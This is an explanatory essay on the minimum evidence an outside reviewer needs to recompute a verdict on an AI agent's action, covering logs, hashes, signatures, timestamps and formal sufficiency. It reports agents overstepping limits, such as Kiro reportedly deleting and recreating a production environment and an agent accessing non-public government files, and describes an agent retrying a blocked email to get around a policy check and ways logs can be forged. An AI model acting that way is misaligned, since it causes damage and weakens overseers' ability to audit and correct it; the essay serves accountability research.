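# The minimum evidence an outside reviewer needs to reproduce a verdict on an AI agent's action

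## What a reviewer is asked to reproduce

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and a surrounding program carries them out. These actions have effects outside the conversation, such as sending an email, moving money or changing a file. An action verdict is a decision, under a stated rule, about whether a single agent action is allowed or complies with a policy. Someone makes this decision after the action or, sometimes, before it.

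A verdict on an agent's action is hard to check from outside because the people who run the agent usually hold the records, the rule and the software that applied the rule. An outside reviewer who wants more than their word has to reach the verdict again from evidence. The literature on how much evidence that takes is new, and much of it consists of 2026 preprints and individual Internet-Drafts. These drafts are proposals that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, and they carry no endorsement from it.

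### A disputed action

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, failed in one region. The Financial Times later reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, make changes to a system, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to GeekWire's account of the report. Amazon blamed user error, saying that someone had misconfigured a role (a set of access permissions) and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon replied around 20 February 2026, according to Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*.

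Both accounts can be true. If the role was too broad, the access system would have let the deletion through, and a check against the permissions in force would return "allowed". That check would not show whether anyone meant to give an agent that power, or who should answer for the outage. An outsider can't settle any of this. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times found that Amazon had posted its review of the outage internally, so the public has only the newspaper's sources and the company's statement.

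Most reviewers are in about the same position as that outsider. They were absent when the agent acted, and they often hear of the action late. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026 and that Services Australia was not notified until 10 September. Operators can be late too. OpenAI linked its own agents to the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. By the time a reviewer hears of the action, the session is over, and what remains "is whatever the operator chose to keep", according to _The evidence.* Family_ (Msebenzi, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft on evidence records.

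### The parts of an agent

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) presents a smaller case, constructed for teaching, that shows the parts more clearly. A firm runs an agent that may read one folder of documents, summarize it and email documents. On 6 March 2026 the agent emails an attachment to press@example.net, after a confirmation appears under a user's name in the agent's chat interface. The firm's policy, P-7, requires a signed-in person to approve a grant, a permission issued by a separate authorization server, before any email with an attachment leaves the firm. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment. The chat confirmation is not a grant, and the server's log holds none for this email.

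Inside the agent, the language model produced a text request to use the email tool with a particular recipient and file. This request is a tool call, and it has no effect until another program, the harness, acts on it. The harness ran the model, read the request, passed it to the mail system, returned the result to the model and wrote an entry in the log, the running record of the session. The model whose output led to the action is the originating model. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and its harness, here the firm. The reviewer comes from outside the firm. The evidence packet is the set of records, references and instructions that arrive with the verdict.

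The phrase "the model sent the email" leaves out the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The guide also distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by announcing that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Likewise, an entry recording that an email was sent does not establish that it was. The harness usually writes that entry, and *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found no other writer in any of the sixteen agent frameworks it audited.

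### Three kinds of verdict

A permission decision comes before the action. Software between the model and the tool inspects the proposed call and lets it through, stops it or holds it for a person. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, a vendor's preprint, writes the decision as a function

(A, P, S) ↦ d

where A is the action in a standard form, P is the policy in a particular version, S is the relevant state of the system at that moment and d is the decision. In Fatmi's worked trace the action is an email, the policy is version 12, and the decision is to defer to a human. The same three inputs give the same decision again. A tighter policy or a changed state turns it into a denial. For a reviewer this is the easiest kind of verdict, because if the three inputs survive, checking it means running a rule.

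A compliance finding is a judgment, made after the action, about what happened. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, allow three results: comply, violate, and undecidable, which applies when the record lacks a field the policy needs. They limit these findings to rules that a machine can check, such as "tool X requires prior user approval". They note that tools that block actions at run time typically do not support this later check. A finding may also need more history than the action's own entry contains. In one of their examples, an agent drafts an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent retries with changed content, and a human approves the second attempt. A reviewer who sees only the sent email cannot tell a clean execution from a retry that got around the policy.

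A permission decision and a compliance finding can differ for the same action. In Zhao's case, the confirmation appeared and the email went out, so any permission check the agent had must have allowed it. The email still violated P-7, provided the server's log of grants is complete. Amazon's misconfigured role would fit the same pattern if the company's account is right.

An evaluation score is the result of a test in which a grader, which may be code, another model or a person, compares a transcript or an outcome with success criteria written in advance. The score depends on those criteria, even when they don't allow for a better solution. Anthropic's guide describes how its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking problem as written because it found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the user a better solution. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental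 Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026), a position paper, centres on a further difficulty, which is that reviewers cannot check whether the code a paper describes produced the numbers it reports. A pass or fail on one trial under a stated criterion can serve as an action verdict, but an average over many trials cannot, because it gives no definite result for any single action.

### Recomputing a verdict is not rerunning the agent

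Suppose the firm concludes that the email of 6 March violated P-7 and gives its records to a reviewer. The reviewer might use them for several tasks that are easy to confuse.

A reviewer may be asked to check that nobody has altered the records. This check only shows that the bytes are unchanged, so it can pass even if a record was false from the start or contains too little to support any verdict.

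Another task is to recompute the verdict, and this is the one that matters for an outside reviewer. The reviewer takes version 3 of P-7, the email's recipient and attachment, and the grants on file, applies the rule, and checks whether the verdict is again "violation". *AID-Guard* (2026), a preprint on authorizing the actions of delegated agents, separates this task from public verification. Public verification covers signatures and the completeness of the chain of evidence and needs no sensitive material, while reproducing the policy decision requires a privileged reviewer who can open the protected records.

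*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) points out that replaying a decision requires only preserving the state that bore on the authorization and checking the decision again under its recorded inputs, not rebuilding the outside world. But *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) notes that its own replay result holds only if the reviewer can obtain the same facts through authorized access. A reviewer therefore cannot recompute a decision from a packet that only refers to records they may not open.

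Rerunning the model is different from reproducing the verdict. Model outputs vary between runs. According to Anthropic's guide, an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Whether a second run sends an identical email or none at all, the first email still went to press@example.net, and the second run is not evidence of whether a grant existed. A rerun is evidence of what the agent tends to do, which can be worth knowing. Keita and Homan draw a similar distinction for published experiments, between being able to repeat an experiment and showing that a reported number came from a particular execution.

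Another question is why the model acted. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution* evaluates its rules on recorded values and resolved facts, not on the model's prose. Fatmi leaves the agent's cognition and the correctness of its intent out of scope. In the email case, Zhao similarly notes that even complete records do not establish what the user meant by the confirmation. Investigators still have good reason to care about causes. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine urges organizations to record which documents and messages an agent consumed, because otherwise investigators cannot reliably establish what influenced it. Such a record helps to repair the agent, but it affects the verdict only when the rule depends on what influenced the agent, as a rule against acting on instructions from untrusted web pages would.

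### Whom the reviewer distrusts

A reviewer who trusted every party would need only the verdict. For each party the reviewer doesn't trust, they need more evidence to replace that party's word.

A reviewer recomputes a verdict because they doubt the party that issued it, so the packet must contain the exact rule and its inputs. If the reviewer also distrusts the model, the model's own statements, such as "the user approved this", can't count as evidence, and the packet needs the tool call itself and proof of the approval from another source. Distrust of the harness requires more evidence, because the harness wrote the log. In Zhao's case, the mail gateway and the authorization server keep their own records, which a reviewer can compare with the agent's log.

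A reviewer who distrusts the operator needs still more evidence. Zhao assumes that the team under audit does not control the gateway and the authorization server, because other teams run them. A reviewer who suspects the whole firm cannot rely on that separation and would want evidence from outside the firm, such as the delivery record of the recipient's mail provider. Distrust does not always follow this order, since a reviewer can trust a well-known harness and distrust the company that configured it.

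Existing designs differ in how much they verify, and the careful ones state their limits. *AID-Guard* checks a replayed decision against signed evidence from its authority store but still trusts that store. *Matoi* (2026), a preprint on re-checking the evidence behind an agent's authorization, acknowledges that its replay verifies the recorded evidence but does not independently establish that the machine that produced it is trustworthy or that the machine's controller is honest. *The EMILIA Protocol* (Schrock, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, starts from the hard case, in which the party deciding whether to rely on a record may have taken no part in the interaction and may trust neither operator. Calling a verdict "independently verifiable" therefore tells a reviewer little unless the reviewer also knows which parties must still be trusted.

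### Hashes, signatures, chains and timestamps

Evidence packets rely heavily on a few cryptographic tools. These tools protect integrity, the property that a record has not changed since someone wrote it. Dai and colleagues stress that integrity does not establish whether the record was true when written.

A hash function turns any file into a short value of fixed length. The same bytes always give the same value, changing one character gives a different one, and with a good function nobody can in practice construct a different file with the same value. In Zhao's case, the gateway hashes every attachment it delivers. If that hash matches the one in a grant, the grant covers the file that was sent. The hash does not show who made the file, when they made it, or whether its contents are accurate. Reordering a request's fields changes its bytes and therefore its hash, so systems put requests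 into a standard form before hashing them. Fatmi's trace reduces three spellings of one email to a single hash.

The signer creates a digital signature for the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. The signature does not show that the contents are true. It also does not show what software held the key, as Sokolov (2026) explains in another individual draft. In Msebenzi's format, the operator signs the record, so a valid signature ties the operator to a statement without confirming it. Keita and Homan insist that the author of an experiment must not hold the signing key, because an author who did could produce any attestation at will.

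A hash chain links log entries by including the hash of each entry in the next. In a toy version that can be worked out on paper, an agent makes payments of 20, 50 and 30 euros. The log calculates a value for each entry by multiplying the previous entry's value by 7, adding the payment amount and keeping the last two digits, starting from zero. Later, someone changes the second payment to 80.

| Payment | Original amount | Stored value | Amount after the change | Recomputed value |
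|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 50 | 90 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The reviewer recomputes 20 for the second entry, finds 90 in the log and knows that something is wrong. If the forger replaces the 90 with 20, the mismatch moves to the third entry, where the stored 60 no longer matches the recomputed 70. If the forger replaces that as well, every value matches, and only someone who kept a copy of the old final value can tell. Real hashes are far longer and much harder to defeat than this one, but anybody who controls the whole log can still rebuild the chain. Zhao therefore asks for a checkpoint, a copy of the chain's state that another party holds. A chain also cannot reveal a payment that nobody logged. If the 50 is left out from the beginning, the values are 20 and 70, with no mismatch.

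Nian and colleagues grade a record's protection as none, append-only, hash-chained or signed. They say the top grade, signed, lets a third party verify the record without relying on the original system. This is true if whoever tampers with the record lacks the signing key, but an operator that holds the key can rebuild the chain and sign it again.

Each time in an ordinary log comes from the clock of the machine that wrote it. A trusted timestamp comes from an outside service, which receives the hash of a record, adds the current time, signs the two together and returns the result. A reviewer who trusts the service knows that the record existed by that time, but the record may be older, and the event it describes may have happened at some other time or never. This matters for rules about order, such as P-7, which requires approval before sending. In Zhao's example of an email that complied,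 the authorization server logged the approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15, so a five-second disagreement between their clocks would be enough to reverse the logged order.

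## When evidence is sufficient and when it is minimal

Hashes, signatures and timestamps can show that a record is intact, but an intact record may still hold too little to settle a verdict. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, September 2026), a preprint on checking the results of agent experiments, defines exactly when a record holds enough. Zhu and Chang wrote the definition for experiments, but it applies equally well to a verdict on one action.

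### Equal evidence, equal verdict

The definition compares complete histories, meaning everything that happened, whether or not anyone recorded it. Let τ stand for one such history and c for a claim, such as "this payment complied with the policy". Then c(τ) is the correct answer to the claim in that history, and φ_E(τ) is what a reviewer would see of the history if the operator had kept only the fields listed in E. The evidence E is sufficient for the claim c exactly when

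for all τ₁, τ₂: φ_E(τ₁) = φ_E(τ₂) ⇒ c(τ₁) = c(τ₂)

For evidence to be sufficient, the claim must have the same answer in every possible history that would leave that evidence behind. When the claim is a verdict on an agent's action, the correct verdict must be the same in all of those histories.

The condition concerns whether the claim is true, not what a checking program outputs. If it depended on the output, an empty record would be sufficient for a program that always declined to answer, as Zhu and Chang point out. The condition also assumes that every complete history has one correct answer. If a rule is worded so loosely that two careful people who knew everything that happened would still disagree, more records won't resolve the disagreement.

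If the condition fails, there are two histories with the same evidence, and the action was allowed in one and forbidden in the other. A reviewer who sees only the evidence has to give the same answer for both, so either "allowed" or "forbidden" would be wrong for one of them. A reviewer who wants never to be wrong therefore has to answer "undecidable". Zhao proves this as a lemma about any "sound" rule, one that never declares a claim supported when it is false or contradicted when it is true. The idea predates AI agents. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) models a log as an assignment of true, false or unknown to each basic fact, because real logs are incomplete.

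A verdict of "undecidable" describes the evidence and does not imply a violation. In one of Zhao's constructed cases, an agent's log entry for an email lists no grant, and a storage migration has destroyed the authorization server's log for that hour. A grant may well have existed. Zhao argues that reporting a violation would be an error, and that the auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

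*Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that blocks a publication both when it finds a fault and when it cannot verify a requirement, but reports the two results separately. A payment system could work the same way and hold any payment on which it cannot reach a verdict.

### A payment of $4,800

Suppose version 3 of a company's payment policy requires human approval once payments to one supplier exceed $5,000 in a day. An agent asks to pay a supplier $4,800, and nobody has approved the payment. Here are two possible histories of that day.

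| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier payments to the supplier | $0 | $600 |
| Payment requested | $4,800 | $4,800 |
| Day's total with this payment | $4,800 | $5,400 |
| Human approval | None | None |
| Correct verdict | Allowed | Forbidden |

A packet might contain the policy text, the supplier's name, the amount, the exact time, the absence of an approval and the agent's whole transcript for this payment, all signed. If the agent never looked up the earlier payments, all of these items could be identical in the two histories. The verdict then can't be determined from the packet, and more log entries about the same $4,800 wouldn't help. Adding the amount already paid, either $0 or $600, would be enough to decide it.

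The verdict does not always depend on the day's total. If the agent had asked to pay $5,200 without approval, the payment would break the rule whatever had happened earlier. If a person had approved the $4,800, it would be allowed in both histories. So a log format that leaves out the total is insufficient for this rule, but some packets in that format still contain enough evidence for a verdict. Someone designing a log has to consider every history that might occur, while a reviewer with one packet only has to check whether all the histories that fit it lead to the same verdict.

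Partial evidence can also be enough for one verdict but not the other. A single bank receipt for an earlier $600 payment shows that the total passed the limit. To show that the total stayed below the limit, the reviewer needs a list of earlier payments that they know is complete, which is much harder to establish.

### One missing field

Nian and colleagues generalize this kind of failure in a proposition about rules that a machine can check. Each rule requires certain fields, which may come from the record of the action itself or from records of related steps, such as an approval. Under the proposition, a rule is undecidable from the log if any required field is absent from all of these records, however many other events the log contains.

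The proof pools all the fields that anyone can recover from the relevant records. Nian and colleagues define a rule as decidable only if this pool contains every field the rule requires. The missing field is in none of the records, so it is not in the pool either, and adding more records that lack it changes nothing. They call this "not a deep result", but it means that a single omission in a log format can make a whole class of rules undecidable. For example, if a firm has twenty payment rules and five of them need a daily total, a log format from which that total cannot be recovered leaves at most fifteen decidable.

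The proof depends on the premise that deciding a rule takes every required field. The unapproved $5,200 payment shows that this premise is stricter than Zhu and Chang's definition, because the record lacks the daily total but every history that fits it gives the same verdict. The premise and the definition are consistent if "required" means that a different value of the field could change the verdict, given everything else in the record. The proposition then applies to the $4,800 payment but not to the $5,200 one.

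Missing fields are also hard to recover later. Nian and colleagues note that analysts can sometimes infer a missing fact from the evidence that survives, for example by using a text's style to identify which of several agents wrote it. But if a field was never recorded and left no trace, no later analysis can recover it. Before the agent acts, an operator therefore has to know which rules a reviewer may want to check.

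### Minimal is not the same as smallest

Sufficient evidence is minimal when removing any part of it would make it insufficient. Minimal evidence can still be more than the least evidence that would suffice. The payment rule shows why, assuming that the policy text is fixed and every entry is accurate.

| Fields kept | Sufficient? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Amount, approval status | No | No |
| Amount, earlier payments, approval status | Yes | Yes |
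| Day's total with this payment, approval status | Yes | Yes |
| Amount, earlier payments, day's total, approval status | Yes | No |

The amount, earlier payments and approval status form a minimal set of evidence, because if any one is removed, the rest fits two histories with opposite verdicts. The day's total and approval status also form a minimal set, with only two parts. Even one simple rule can therefore have more than one minimal set. A reviewer may have good reason to prefer the larger one, since a bank can confirm the earlier payments, while the total may come from the agent's own software.

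Testing whether a set of evidence is minimal is fairly easy. Removing evidence can never make an insufficient set sufficient, so it is enough to remove one part at a time and check whether the rest still decides every case. Finding the smallest set is harder because it means considering quite different fields that might also decide every case.

The minimum evidence also depends on the claim. For the same payment, a reviewer needs only the amount to check the claim "the agent asked for less than $5,000", but needs the total and the approval status to check "the payment complied with version 3". There may be no record the company could keep that would let a reviewer verify "the person who approved it understood what it was for".

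*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a preprint on the records of institutional decisions, defines a record as sufficient if it is true and if a reader can use it, with the items it cites, to explain a decision, see its limits, re-derive it and challenge it. Brandes uses a removal test much like the one above to argue that such a record must answer ten questions, because at least one of the four uses fails if any question is left unanswered. Only five of the ten serve re-derivation. They cover what someone asserted, what material the decision-maker considered, which rule applied and how, what status resulted, and whether anyone can repeat the decision. A reviewer who only wants to recompute the verdict on a blocked payment doesn't need to know, for example, where the supplier can send a complaint.

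Brandes accepts a record that states that the decision cannot be repeated, as long as it explains why. Such a record is insufficient under Zhu and Chang's definition. The stricter definition is the right one for a reviewer who has to reach the same verdict independently, though a record that states that this is impossible is still better than one that leaves this out.

### How distrust raises the minimum

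The definition compares *possible* histories, and which histories a reviewer counts as possible depends on whom they trust. A reviewer who trusts every party therefore needs only the verdict. If the program that records verdicts is certain to be right, the payment was allowed in every possible history where the program recorded "allowed". The verdict alone is then sufficient, and it is also minimal because removing it would leave no evidence.

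If the program may be wrong, it could have written "allowed" about a forbidden payment, so its verdict alone doesn't establish whether the payment was allowed. The reviewer instead needs the amount, the earlier payments and the approval status. If the reviewer also doubts the company's figure for earlier payments, that figure isn't sufficient evidence either, and the reviewer needs the bank's records.

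The less a reviewer trusts the sources, the more histories remain possible. Evidence that satisfies a distrustful reviewer therefore also satisfies a trusting one who applies the same rule, but the reverse is often false. If a reviewer trusts no source, any entry might be forged, so every packet fits both verdicts and no evidence is sufficient. Zhao assumes that the audited party may leave actions out but never invents them, and that independent record-keepers are accurate. The proofs about omitted actions hold only under those assumptions.

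A reviewer who examines only the record, however closely, must still trust that it is true. Brandes made 164 altered copies of three invented decision records, each with one defect, and ran a standard check of their structure. The check rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113, which had emptied fields, missing domain-specific fields or internal contradictions. Brandes added stricter checks that caught those too, but chose the defects and designed the checks, so the counts illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is. A false record that was complete and consistent passed every check, because no procedure that reads only the record can distinguish it from a true record with the same contents.

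### Testing the definition on simulated trades

Zhu and Chang tried out their definition on simulated hotel bookings, in which software buyers and sellers trade with each other. Each buyer has a private profile that gives the value of every part of an offer and the value of the buyer's best alternative. The seller is either a script or a language model. For an accepted offer, the results follow from simple arithmetic:

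buyer surplus = value − price − value of the alternative

seller profit = price − cost

welfare = buyer surplus + seller profit = value − cost − value of the alternative

Suppose a buyer values a room at $200, has an alternative worth $30 and pays $120 for a room that costs the seller $80. The buyer's surplus is $50 and the seller's profit is $40, so welfare is $90. If the buyer's private value were $160, the buyer would still gain $10 and could accept the same offer in the same words, but welfare would be $50. A transcript without the private profile is therefore insufficient for a claim about welfare.

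The study covers twelve claims. Eight concern a single transaction: whether it completed, the three amounts above, the share of the best possible welfare it achieved, the quality of the match, and whether each of two guardrails (restrictions on how the agents trade) operated. The other four concern a whole experiment: whether sellers responded to incentives in the expected direction, whether the compared groups differed only in the intervention, whether the results were stable across repeated runs, and whether the accounting was complete. The transaction claims have the same form as an action verdict, since each applies a fixed rule to the facts of one event, although none of the twelve is a finding of "allowed" or "forbidden".

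Zhu and Chang fixed the specification and its hash before they wrote the verifier, the program that checks the claims. They ran it on 1,392 past records from six experiments they had already audited by hand in *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026), and its results matched all five of their manual verdicts. In one experiment, the group without guardrails received offers as whole bundles, while the group with guardrails received a base room with optional extras. The comparison mixed two changes, and the verifier marked it invalid. In another, guardrails appeared to raise the result by 37.6, but the 95% interval ran from −34.2 to 109.3, and the verifier returned "inconclusive".

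The verifier's agreement with all five manual verdicts is weaker evidence than it sounds. Zhu and Chang concede that a program giving one fixed answer per type of claim could have matched so few labels, although two artificial test cases showed that the verifier doesn't simply abstain on the claims it had called inconclusive. They also produced both the manual verdicts and the verifier, so the agreement shows that they automated their own audit faithfully, but not whether the audit was right.

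Their "inconclusive" is also broader than "undecidable". Of the 24 results for the six past experiments, 12 were inconclusive. In ten of these, the experiment had never specified what the claim needed to be tested against, and in the other two the data were too weak to meet the threshold.

The replay results are stronger. For all 600 records from scripted sellers, the verifier recomputed everything from the seller's policy to the final amounts and matched the originals exactly. For the other 792, which came from the language-model experiments, it started from the recorded offer, without regenerating the model's text, and matched every later choice and amount. In 210 of those records, the offer came from a fixed menu, so the verifier could recompute the offer too.

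Zhu and Chang then compared five kinds of evidence by how many of the twelve claims each one determines.

| Evidence kept | Claims determined | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reported results only | 0 of 12 | Inputs to the claims, plan of the experiment |
| Transcript and reported results | 0 of 12 | Private profile, choice procedure, protocol, coverage |
| Generic signed receipt | 0 of 12 | Inputs specific to each claim |
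| Transaction receipt with private data opened | 6 of 12 | Guardrail operation, plan of the experiment |
| Full ClaimReceipt record | 12 of 12 | None for these twelve claims |

A reported profit scores zero because Zhu and Chang asked whether the evidence determines the true answer, and a reported number does so only for a reader who trusts whoever reported it. The transcript's zero is more surprising, because a transcript is probably the first thing most people would ask for. The record's 12 of 12 is less impressive, because Zhu and Chang designed the record around these particular claims and describe it as sufficient by construction.

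To check for redundancy, the researchers divided the record into 13 groups of fields, such as the private profile, the costs and the scoring software, and removed one group at a time. Every removal left at least one claim undetermined. Some claims need much more of the record than others. According to the researchers' own list of dependencies, whether a trade completed depends on four groups, while complete accounting depends on ten.

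The single-removal test is weaker evidence of minimality than it seems. It checked that the verifier stopped answering when a group on Zhu and Chang's list was missing, which tested the program against the list but could not show that the list was correct. Single removals would have been enough if each had produced two histories with the same remaining evidence but different answers. Zhu and Chang do not claim that the record is minimal across all combinations of individual fields. A group may contain unnecessary fields, and a different, smaller record might work as well.

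They also planted 11 faults and made eight harmless changes. The verifier gave the expected answer on all 11 faults, including a guardrail marked as active with no record of it intervening, selective reporting, and a change in the scoring software. It raised no false alarms over the harmless changes, such as reordered fields or extra spaces. The researchers designed the faults themselves, and nobody knows how well the verifier would do on faults that arise in ordinary use.

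All of these tests used past records. For the last one, Zhu and Chang fixed a list of 30 assignments before any model ran, pairing each of 15 buyer profiles with two conditions, one with guardrails and one without. With all 30 final receipts, 24 for accepted offers and six for rejected ones, the verifier passed both coverage and accounting. When they withheld the last receipt, the other 29 still formed a valid chain, but coverage and accounting both became inconclusive because there were 30 assignments on the list. In a separate test, they kept all the receipts but withheld the private profiles. Coverage still passed, while all eight transaction claims became inconclusive, as they had predicted in writing beforehand. Even the seller's profit, which is on the public receipt, became inconclusive, because a reader could no longer check that the buyer would have accepted the offer.

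The study used one simulated hotel market and mainly one family of models. One operator held the keys for every role, including the auditor's, so nobody had to deal with a party they distrusted. The system also cannot detect a transaction that someone withheld from it, or a buyer profile that is consistent but false.

Another weakness is in the specification itself. Zhu and Chang asked a language model to read it and predict the verifier's answers on eleven items. The first attempt ran out of space before producing an answer. In a second attempt, which departed from the planned procedure, only three of the eleven predictions matched. They traced most of the errors to a gap in the specification, which never states whether a given fault happens before or after the records are committed. Because they tested only one model, they can't tell how much of the failure was due to the text and how much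 to the model. Even so, the result suggests that a reviewer with all the right records can still reach a different verdict if they interpret the rule differently.

### Mistaking a record for an answer

A reviewer can also make the simpler mistake of assuming that a log is enough because it exists. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this the "container fallacy". For example, if a firewall permits an agent's call and the call turns out to be destructive, the firewall log shows only that the call was let through, but a reviewer could easily take it as a record of the destruction too.

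Solozobov's *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a later preprint, measures how often simple checks make this mistake. It contains 64 synthetic cases built from eight types of agent record. Eight cases are complete, and the other 56 are damaged in seven ways, which include removing the policy, removing the chain of delegated authority, introducing conflicting identities, and keeping only the final action. Fixed rules, with no human judges, determine whether each record has enough evidence to answer questions about the decision, including who acted, on whose authority and under which policy.

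| Check | Cases called sufficient | Wrongly called sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "sufficient" | 64 | 56 (87.5%) |
| A trace exists | 56 | 48 (75%) |
| A record in a valid format exists | 56 | 48 (75%) |
| A ledger entry exists | 40 | 32 (50%) |
| Four standard kinds of document all exist | 8 | 0 |
| The record passes the validator for its type | 8 | 0 |
| Solozobov's property-by-property scorer | 8 | 0 |

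The simplest checks do badly. Checking for a trace is only slightly better than calling everything sufficient. All three simple checks failed on every case where the policy or the delegated authority was missing, and a reviewer can hardly assess an agent's action without those fields.

The benchmark gives weaker support for examining each property separately. A plain checklist and an ordinary validator also never gave a false "sufficient", and their results on whole cases match those of Solozobov's scorer. Solozobov describes these simple checks as deliberately weak. The cases are synthetic, so the percentages don't estimate how often real reviewers are misled. The cases also test whether expected information is present and consistent, which is an easier standard than showing that no two possible histories with different verdicts both fit the record.

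The scorer was much less reliable at identifying what a record lacked. It judged individual properties correctly 56.25% of the time, compared with an average of 50% for random guessing between "sufficient" and "insufficient". It did worst on the action itself (what the agent requested, what the system allowed and what the system carried out), getting 16 of 64 judgments right.

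## What the record of one action must contain

Most rules about agents' actions draw on the same eight kinds of evidence, although no single list fits every verdict because rules depend on different facts. For example, a payment rule may depend on the day's total, while an email rule may depend on the recipient. The first kind includes the effect-setting arguments, the values that determine what an action does, such as the recipient, the amount or the hash of a file.

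| Evidence | Question it answers | What a reviewer can't decide without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action and effect-setting arguments | What exactly did the agent do? | Whether the email carried the approved file to the approved recipient |
| Identity of the agent and of the person it acted for | Who acted, and for whom? | Whether the agent sent the email, and whether that person could authorize it |
| Policy text and version | Which rule applied? | Whether the rule in force that day allowed the email |
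| Version of the program that applied the policy | How did the software interpret the rule? | Whether a different result on recomputing comes from the evidence or from changed software |
| Facts the rule depends on, and who vouched for them | What was true at the time, and who says so? | Whether a condition such as "the recipient is a client" held |
| Grant | What did a person permit? | Whether the approval covers this email |
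| Order of events | What came first? | Whether the approval came before the email or after it |
| Outcome reported by the receiving system | Did the action take effect? | Whether anything was delivered |

### From the request to the outcome

A log can list an action without recording what the action did. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database call but neither the query nor the data returned. They measure separately how many relevant actions appear in a log and how many of the necessary fields an auditor can recover for each action. This log would score well on the first measure and badly on the second. If a rule forbade reading customers' bank details, a reviewer could not tell from this log whether the agent had read them.

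Software may also change an action's arguments before it runs. In one example from *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026), an agent requests a quarterly report, and a policy rewrites the request so that the report comes back with substitute values in place of personal details. A reviewer would need the original request to judge what the agent tried to do, and the rewritten one to judge what it did.

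Recording only the agent that made the final call can hide who was responsible. In another example from Nian and colleagues, one agent hands a task to a second, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records the second agent's call but not who started the task. Technical access doesn't prove authority either. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a junior underwriter who has access to the system that handles a case but not the authority to decide the case.

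Logs often leave out the policy version. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) note in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a trace can record an agent's tool calls without the version that allowed them. A version number alone may not be enough, because under *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, a version applies only if its date, transition rule and scope fit the case. If a person approves an email under one version and the agent sends it under the next, the reviewer needs the transition rule to know which version applies.

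The record must identify the program that applies the policy, because software has to settle details that the policy's text leaves open. Policy P-7, the rule in Zhao's constructed email case, covers attachments sent outside example-firm.com. One release of a checking program might treat an address at mail.example-firm.com as inside the firm, and the next might treat it as outside. The two releases would then give opposite verdicts on the same email under the same policy. Zhu and Chang guard against this in their experiments by recording hashes of the programs that read, check and score each offer.

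Some rules depend mostly on the order of events. Nian and colleagues mention a rule that forbids external network calls after access to a certain class of data unless the data has been sanitized. A log that listed the access, the sanitizing and the call but not their order could fit either verdict. Brömme (2026), in the working paper *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, points out that when records refer back to earlier ones, they establish only the order their writer declared.

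The agent's own statement is the weakest evidence of an action's outcome. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark for shopping by AI agents, treats an agent's record of an offer as evidence only that the agent reports having seen it. A confirmation signed by the merchant shows that the merchant committed to the terms, but the terms may still be untrue. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a verifier that counts a message between organizations as received only if the receiver has signed a receipt. A successful transmission or a log entry isn't enough. Even a signed receipt doesn't show that the receiver handled the message correctly.

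### One email policy, five states of evidence

Zhao's firm says that "a person approves every external email". That statement doesn't specify a policy, a period or any records, so Zhao replaces it with the narrower claim that every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment in March 2026 complied with version 3 of P-7. P-7 requires a person to grant permission beforehand for the recipient and the attachment, so a grant that the agent obtains on its own behalf doesn't count.

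The records relevant to the claim are the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. One email that broke the policy would refute the claim about March, so supporting it requires finding that every email complied.

Suppose the reviewer receives only the agent's configuration, which lists the tools it may use and includes the setting that turns on an approval step. The configuration shows that the agent could email any domain, although its task involved only one outside lawyer. The reviewer can't tell whether the claim about March is true, because the configuration doesn't record the emails the agent sent.

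On 4 March the agent sent email tx-19. Its log entry lists grant g-5531, a recipient and an attachment hash. The authorization server recorded that a user called Alvarez approved that grant, for the same recipient and hash, four seconds before the gateway recorded the delivery. The gateway computed the attachment's hash itself, and it matches. The grant has a valid signature and had not expired. The email complied because three separately written records agree on everything P-7 requires. The claim about March remains unverified until someone has matched every other delivery in the same way.

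The agent's log and the gateway's log agree on the recipient and attachment of tx-23, the email to press@example.net on 6 March. The agent's log also contains a chat confirmation under Alvarez's name, but no reference to a grant. The server's log is complete for the period in which someone could have issued a grant, and it contains none covering this email. The email therefore violated P-7, and that violation refutes the claim about March.

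The confirmation shows only that the chat interface recorded an event under Alvarez's account. Zhao quotes a draft from an Internet Engineering Task Force working group, according to which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". But the requirement of a grant for each of these emails comes from P-7, so the same records might have shown compliance under a policy that accepted chat confirmations.

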